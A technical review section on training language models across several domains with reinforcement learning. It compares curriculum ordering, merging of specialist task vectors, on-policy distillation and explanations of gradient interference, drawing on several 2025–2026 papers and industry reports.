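In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used measurements to choose the order of training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on coding, mathematics, general questions and creative writing. They scored the first three with rules and used an AI judge to compare pairs of responses for creative writing.

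They first trained a separate model on each domain and tested it on the other three. Their measure, backward transfer, is the change in the logarithm of a score:

transfer from k to i = log(score on i after training on k) − log(score on i before)

The next table expresses these effects as percentage changes, calculated from the average scores that Li and colleagues report.

| Trained on | Coding | Mathematics | General questions | Writing |
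|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | – | −0.7% | −3.4% | −3.5% |
| Mathematics | +1.0% | – | −8.7% | 0% |
| General questions | +3.0% | −0.7% | – | −15.1% |
| Writing | +1.7% | +0.9% | +1.2% | – |
| Sum of log changes | +0.06 | −0.01 | −0.11 | −0.20 |

Training on other domains harms coding least and writing most. The method therefore orders domains from least to most easily forgotten, starting with coding, then mathematics, general questions and finally writing, which no later training can damage.

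The same numbers predict the final scores if training on a domain always brings its score to the same level and each domain's effect on the others stays constant. For example, a model trained only on general questions scored 51.3 on them. Training on writing afterward multiplies that score by 1.012, which predicts 51.9, and the measured score was 52.2. In the opposite order, training on general questions would reduce the writing score from 78.3 to about 66.

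| Training | Mathematics | General questions | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.5 | 41.5 | 29.6 | 74.2 |
| Only the domain tested | 56.9 | 51.3 | 36.1 | 78.3 |
| All domains mixed | 54.8 | 48.8 | 32.1 | 83.0 |
| Recommended order | 60.4 | 52.2 | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The recommended order beat mixed training in every domain, by an average of 3.4 points. More than half of the gain in mathematics came from AMC23, one of six mathematics tests, where the recommended order scored 70 and mixed training scored 51. Li and colleagues used test scores to measure transfer, so they chose the order using the same kind of results they later reported. Measuring transfer on separate problems would remove the advantage this gave the recommended order. The method also requires a full training run for each domain before the main run begins.

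Writing reached 84.2, above the 78.3 that the simple prediction gave. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to entropy. Training on coding and mathematics lowered entropy in every domain, while training on writing raised it. To imitate the effect of the earlier stages, they trained a model on writing alone with less random sampling, and its score rose from 78.3 to 82.5. Training on general questions with slightly more random sampling cut that score from 51.4 to 13.9, which suggests why training on writing first could be harmful.

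Cai and colleagues also based their advice on entropy but recommended the opposite order, with chat before mathematics. They started from a pretrained model, while Li and colleagues started from one that already followed instructions and may have needed less exploration. The two studies also used different rewards for open-ended answers. Developers therefore cannot use entropy alone to decide which domain to train first, and the best order may depend on the model.

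Some developers avoid the choice by training a separate specialist model for each domain and then combining them, as *XBot-Omni* (2026) describes for a model that interacts with people through a robot.

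## Specialist models trained apart and combined afterwards

Training a separate specialist for each domain also lets researchers measure interference. While a specialist trains, only its own domain's rewards change its weights. If joint training loses performance through interference, specialists combined afterward should beat a jointly trained model that saw the same data. A tie is harder to interpret, because combining specialists can also cause interference.

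### Two ways to combine specialists

The cheaper method is to merge weights. Each specialist's task vector, τ, is the difference between its weights and those of the common starting model. The developer adds the task vectors to the starting weights, scaled by a constant λ:

merged weights = starting weights + λ · (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Here is an invented example with three weights and λ = 1.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
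|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Mathematics specialist | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Chat specialist | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Merged model | 1.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The merged model keeps the full change to each of the first two weights. The specialists moved the third weight in opposite directions, so the merged model loses half of the mathematics specialist's change and reverses the chat specialist's change. A popular variant called TIES first discards the smallest changes and then, for each weight, keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. If the first step discarded nothing here, the third weight would end at −0.4.

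Researchers often compare two task vectors by their cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular (orthogonal) ones and −1 for opposite ones. The two task vectors in the example, (0.3, 0, −0.2) and (0, 0.4, 0.1), have a cosine of −0.13, so they are nearly perpendicular even though they conflict on one weight.

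The other method, on-policy distillation, trains a single student on responses that the student writes itself. The specialist for the prompt's domain acts as the teacher and judges every token:

advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a 20% probability and the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is log 3 ≈ 1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is −1.39. GRPO reinforces an odd phrase in a correct answer along with the rest, while distillation discourages the phrase unless the teacher uses it too.

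### Less interference than supervised fine-tuning

Merging works only if the specialists' changes are compatible, which depends on how the specialists were trained. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science, logic and code. The table shows the average percentage-point change from the starting model over six tests, for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

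| Training | GRPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 7B | Fine-tuning, 1.5B | Fine-tuning, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists, each tested on its own domain | +9.3 | +6.5 | +5.5 | +3.8 |
| All domains mixed | +8.9 | +5.6 | +5.2 | +4.7 |
| One domain after another | +10.2 | +7.5 | −8.3 | −11.7 |
| Task vectors added | +6.6 | +3.3 | −9.2 | −16.4 |
| Task vectors merged with TIES | +8.0 | +5.1 | – | – |
| Task vectors added, then brief further training | +10.7 | +8.0 | – | – |

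Adding the task vectors of fine-tuned specialists produced a model worse than the one the specialists were trained from, but adding those of GRPO specialists preserved some of the improvement. Zhu and colleagues report 95% retention for the merged 7B model, but that figure includes the accuracy the model had before training, and the merged model kept only about half of the specialists' gains.

Mixed training beat both plain merges, so these results do not suggest that training the domains together hurt performance. The only merged model that beat mixed training was trained further on a sample 5% the size of the original data.

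Zhu and colleagues explain the difference between GRPO and fine-tuning with two mechanisms. The first comes from the way GRPO computes advantages. Let Sₖ be the gradient that would make response k more likely, and S̄ the average of these gradients over a group of G responses. The advantages Aₖ in a group add up to zero, so subtracting S̄ from every gradient changes nothing:

(1/G) · Σ Aₖ Sₖ = (1/G) · Σ Aₖ (Sₖ − S̄)

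Any component that the responses' gradients share therefore cancels. Suppose two answers to a mathematics problem have gradients (5, 1, 0) and (5, −1, 0), and two answers to a logic puzzle have gradients (−5, 0, 1) and (−5, 0, −1). Fine-tuning on the first answer to each produces gradients that conflict severely, with an inner product of −25. With advantages of 1 and −1, GRPO's averaged gradients are (0, 1, 0) for the mathematics problem and (0, 0, 1) for the logic puzzle, which are perpendicular.

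The other mechanism is that, under GRPO, the model trains on its own responses. These tend to resemble each other, so little remains after the part they share cancels. Fine-tuning instead pulls the model toward text from another source. In the experiments, task vectors averaged about 0.03 in length after GRPO and 7.4 after fine-tuning. The cosine between vectors for different tasks was around 0.00001 for GRPO and at least 0.1 in absolute value for fine-tuning.

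This theory explains why the updates are small better than why they are perpendicular. Zhu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the inner product of two tasks' gradients that is low when the gradients are short, but short vectors can still point in opposite directions. They also argue that independent random vectors in a space with so many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. However, the gradients cannot be purely random, or the model would learn nothing, and their argument does not show how the systematic parts of two tasks' gradients relate.

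Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, directly tested how one task's update affects another task's model. They trained specialists from Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and document ranking, then merged them in pairs. They also moved each specialist's weights gradually toward the merged model and, for comparison, by the same distance in a random direction.

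The random change did little harm to any specialist. Moving toward the merged model clearly harmed the fine-tuned specialists but barely affected those trained with GRPO. The harm to the fine-tuned specialists therefore came from the other task's update rather than from a general sensitivity to change.

After merging with TIES, fine-tuned specialists lost an average of 19% of their scores and GRPO specialists lost 7.1%. On logic puzzles, however, the GRPO specialists lost 24% with TIES and 56% when the researchers averaged the weights. Averaging two models halves each one's changes, so some of the larger loss may come from dilution rather than conflict.

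Ren and colleagues also separated some of the causes. In mathematics, the task vector's length was 6.50 after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.36 after fine-tuning on the model's own successful responses, and 0.78 after GRPO. Training on the model's own text accounts for much of the reduction. Learning from failures also helped, since specialists trained without any negative advantages lost more when merged.

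Another cause is that updates shrink as the model succeeds more often. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate of p, the average size of a GRPO advantage in a large group is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at a success rate of 50% and 0.2 at 99%. This protection may not extend to reward models, because they give almost every response a slightly different score and GRPO rescales even tiny differences to the same spread.

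### Merging compared with joint training

McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, compared merging specialists with joint training on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes everyday tasks across simulated apps. One Qwen3-8B specialist trained on the easiest tasks, another on tasks of medium difficulty, and a joint model on both sets. McClendon merged the specialists with TIES and with RAM+, a method designed for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The original model completed 6.6% of the 168 new tasks in the test.

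| Model | Tasks completed | Average share of checks passed per task |
|---|---|---|
| Trained jointly on both sets | 16.1% | 53.9% |
| Specialists merged with RAM+ | 15.5% | 45.9% |
| Specialists merged with TIES | 14.3% | 44.6% |
| Specialist in medium tasks | 13.7% | 52.3% |
| Specialist in easy tasks | 12.5% | 37.9% |

The joint model completed one more task than the RAM+ merge and three more than the TIES merge, differences easily explained by chance (p = 1.00 and p = 0.66). But the test could also have missed a substantial difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the joint model's completion rate alone runs from 10.7% to 21.4%. Each model was trained once, for about ten iterations, and none completed more than one of the 63 hardest tasks. The specialists differed only in the difficulty of their training tasks, so joint training may have caused little interference.

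The joint model clearly beat both merges on the share of checks passed, which is a more sensitive measure. McClendon warns against concluding that merging failed, because the medium specialist also beat the merges on this measure but not on completed tasks, and a repeat run might give different results. Still, the gap weakens the tie as evidence that the two methods are equivalent.

Wu, Yang and colleagues ran a broader comparison that included distillation in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026). They trained specialists in mathematics, science, code, instruction following and tool use from two Qwen3 models, and used data from the same five domains for mixed training. The table shows results for one mathematics test (AIME 2026) and one instruction-following test (IFBench), along with the average of all eight tests.

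| Method | Mathematics, 4B | Instructions, 4B | Average, 4B | Mathematics, 8B | Instructions, 8B | Average, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.1 | 30.3 | 57.0 | 14.6 | 25.9 | 42.0 |
| Specialist for each domain | 58.4 | 49.0 | 63.9 | 39.9 | 42.8 | 53.8 |
| Merged weights | 61.6 | 41.0 | 63.7 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 53.7 |
| Mixed training | 59.0 | 39.8 | 62.3 | 47.2 | 37.9 | 54.6 |
| Distillation | 57.5 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 53.2 |

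Of the three combined methods, merging had the highest average for the smaller model and mixed training had the highest for the larger one. Mixed training raised the 8B model's mathematics score 7.3 points above the specialist's. Wu and colleagues attribute this to helpful transfer, since training on any one of mathematics, science and code improved the other two.

Instruction following did not benefit in the same way, and both merging and mixed training scored 5 to 9 points below the specialist. Interference during joint training cannot explain the merged model's loss, because its specialists never trained together. A simpler explanation is that both methods gave instruction following less weight. It made up 19% of the mixed data, and the merge kept only 60% of each specialist's change. Distillation preserved the skill much better but did not beat its teachers on average, as expected when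 a student is trained to imitate them.

### Why measurements of gradient conflict disagree

The nearly perpendicular updates in these studies seem hard to reconcile with the frequent conflicts that Cai and colleagues measured between mathematics and chat. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhu, Ren and McClendon used only tasks that a program could grade, while Cai and colleagues' chat reward came from a reward model.

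But rewards cannot explain every case of damage. In the sequential run described in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, training on question answering harmed mathematics more than training on creative writing did, even though the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero throughout a joint run on the same domains.

How researchers average their measurements explains more. In that joint run, mathematics and question answering consistently conflicted in some modules and consistently agreed in others, and these effects largely canceled in the figure for the whole model. Averaging over prompts can hide conflict in the same way. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) reports that interactions between prompts from five domains were sometimes helpful and sometimes harmful, but added up to almost nothing.

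Sampling noise also pushes the cosine toward zero. Suppose two tasks' true gradients have length 1 and point in opposite directions, and sampling adds unrelated noise of length 10 to each. The measured cosine is then about −1/101, or −0.01. A researcher who counts negative inner products would record a conflict, even though the size of the cosine suggests almost none.

The timing of the measurement also matters. Cai and colleagues compared gradients within one shared model during training, whereas the merging studies compared the total changes in separately trained models. The similarity between those total changes can vary as training goes on. In the AppWorld study, the cosine between the two specialists' task vectors rose from 0.002 after one iteration to 0.103 after nine. For comparison, the cosine was below 0.0001 for random updates of the same form and about 0.8 for two checkpoints of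 the same run.

Averaging is the best supported of these explanations, because the same run produced both the near-zero cosine and the local conflicts. The effect of the reward type remains untested. Researchers could test it by training the same model on the same chat prompts, once with a reward model and once with a rule, and measuring both the gradients during training and the final task vectors.

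### How perpendicular updates can still interfere

Even perpendicular updates can affect the same behavior. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, a × b, and both start at 1. Two specialists are each trained to output 2. Training raises a to 2 in one and b to 2 in the other, so their task vectors are perpendicular. The merged model has both changes, so it outputs 4 instead of 2.

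Language models have many such dependencies, because each layer works on the output of earlier ones. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* compared the 10% of neurons that changed most in each specialist. For every pair of domains, less than 19% of the neurons in either set were in both. The neurons most active on mathematics and on question answering overlapped by 51.5%, so these two domains relied on many of the same neurons even though their specialists had mostly changed different ones. Creative writing shared fewer active neurons with the other domains, at 26% to 30%.

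The paper also gives a mathematical reason why gradient conflict can miss the damage. If later training moves the weights by δ, the mathematics loss changes by approximately:

g · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the mathematics loss and H describes its curvature. Gradient comparisons capture only the first term, which is close to zero once mathematics training has converged. The second term can still be large if δ points in a direction of high curvature. At the end of mathematics training, curvature was four to seven times as high along the direction the researchers had linked to damage as along comparable random directions.

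Wu and colleagues found a similar mismatch between weights and behavior. The task vectors of the instruction-following and tool-use specialists were nearly perpendicular, but instruction-following training caused the clearest loss in tool use of any pair.

Tests can also miss interference after a merge. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) reports that interference depends on both the pair of tasks and the kind of input. A merged model could show no interference on prompts in the chat format used for training but still show it on plain text, so the paper recommends testing with both.

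### Specialists in large training runs

Several companies now combine specialists through on-policy distillation, and three give interference as a reason. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing V3.2's mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation from more than ten teachers, to avoid the losses often seen with mixed training or merged weights. DeepSeek had adopted the mixed stage to limit forgetting.

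NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives the most specific account. NVIDIA trained the model on most domains one after another, starting with instruction following because training on it could lower scores on tests of human preference. Later preference training had little effect on instruction following as long as the model reasoned before answering. When preference training also included answers without reasoning, instruction following dropped too far to recover fully. NVIDIA could train the model on science questions, tool calling and structured output together without losses, but adding other domains to long-context training hurt unrelated skills. It therefore added a distillation stage with three teachers partway through training to restore skills that had declined.

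None of these reports isolates the benefit of training specialists separately. Doing so would require a comparison with a joint run that used the same data and total computation, including the computation used for the teachers. DeepSeek's account of the switch gives no results from a mixed run of V4. Xiaomi compares its method with traditional post-training on one mathematics test and one coding test, and otherwise reports only scores before and after distillation.

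| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Difficult chat prompts (Arena-Hard) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student matched or nearly matched its best teacher on most tests, but its creative writing score fell by 3.9 points. No specialist was better at creative writing than the student's starting version, so the student had no stronger teacher to learn from. Distillation in other domains may have changed how the student wrote, which would be another case of transfer across prompts.

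In NVIDIA's comparison from the same starting point, distillation raised the creative writing score from 40.6 to 71.0 in 52 steps, while preference training took 160 steps to reach 71.2. The 52 steps exclude the training of the teacher, which had itself learned through preference training. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern: distillation took little compute once the specialists existed, but the most compute overall when their training was included.

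Distillation can also bring back unequal influence between domains. *Open-MOPD* (2026) traces these imbalances partly to differences in response length and in how far the student lags behind each teacher. If two domains have the same number of prompts and every token counts equally, the one with 10,000-token responses has 20 times the influence of the one with 500-token responses. Merging the specialists can give the student a better start. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a merge of specialists that handle text and images closed 67% of the gap to the teachers before any distillation.

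DeepSeek also uses specialists to separate rewards that would otherwise compete within a response. It trained different specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty, and distinguished the levels by response format. The final model can therefore learn to answer briefly in one mode and reason at length in another, rather than settle on a single compromise between accuracy and brevity.

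There is much less evidence on style, persona and safety. Xiaomi lists safety among its teachers' domains, but its table of results before and after distillation includes no safety test. NVIDIA had a teacher for human preferences, and its preference data included safety examples, but it measured that teacher's effect with chat and writing scores. None of the three companies reports a test of persona, and the controlled comparisons of merging and joint training used only automatically graded tasks.

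In principle, distillation could confine a habit like ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to Nerdy prompts. A specialist trained with the Nerdy reward would score only responses to those prompts. A specialist that had never received that reward would score the answer to a tax question, and it would give "goblin" a low probability. Training would then discourage the habit on ordinary prompts, much like the penalty that Zhao and colleagues used to keep a model's behavior unchanged when it had no system prompt. This would fail if the specialists all started from a model that already mentioned goblins, because every specialist could then pass the habit on.
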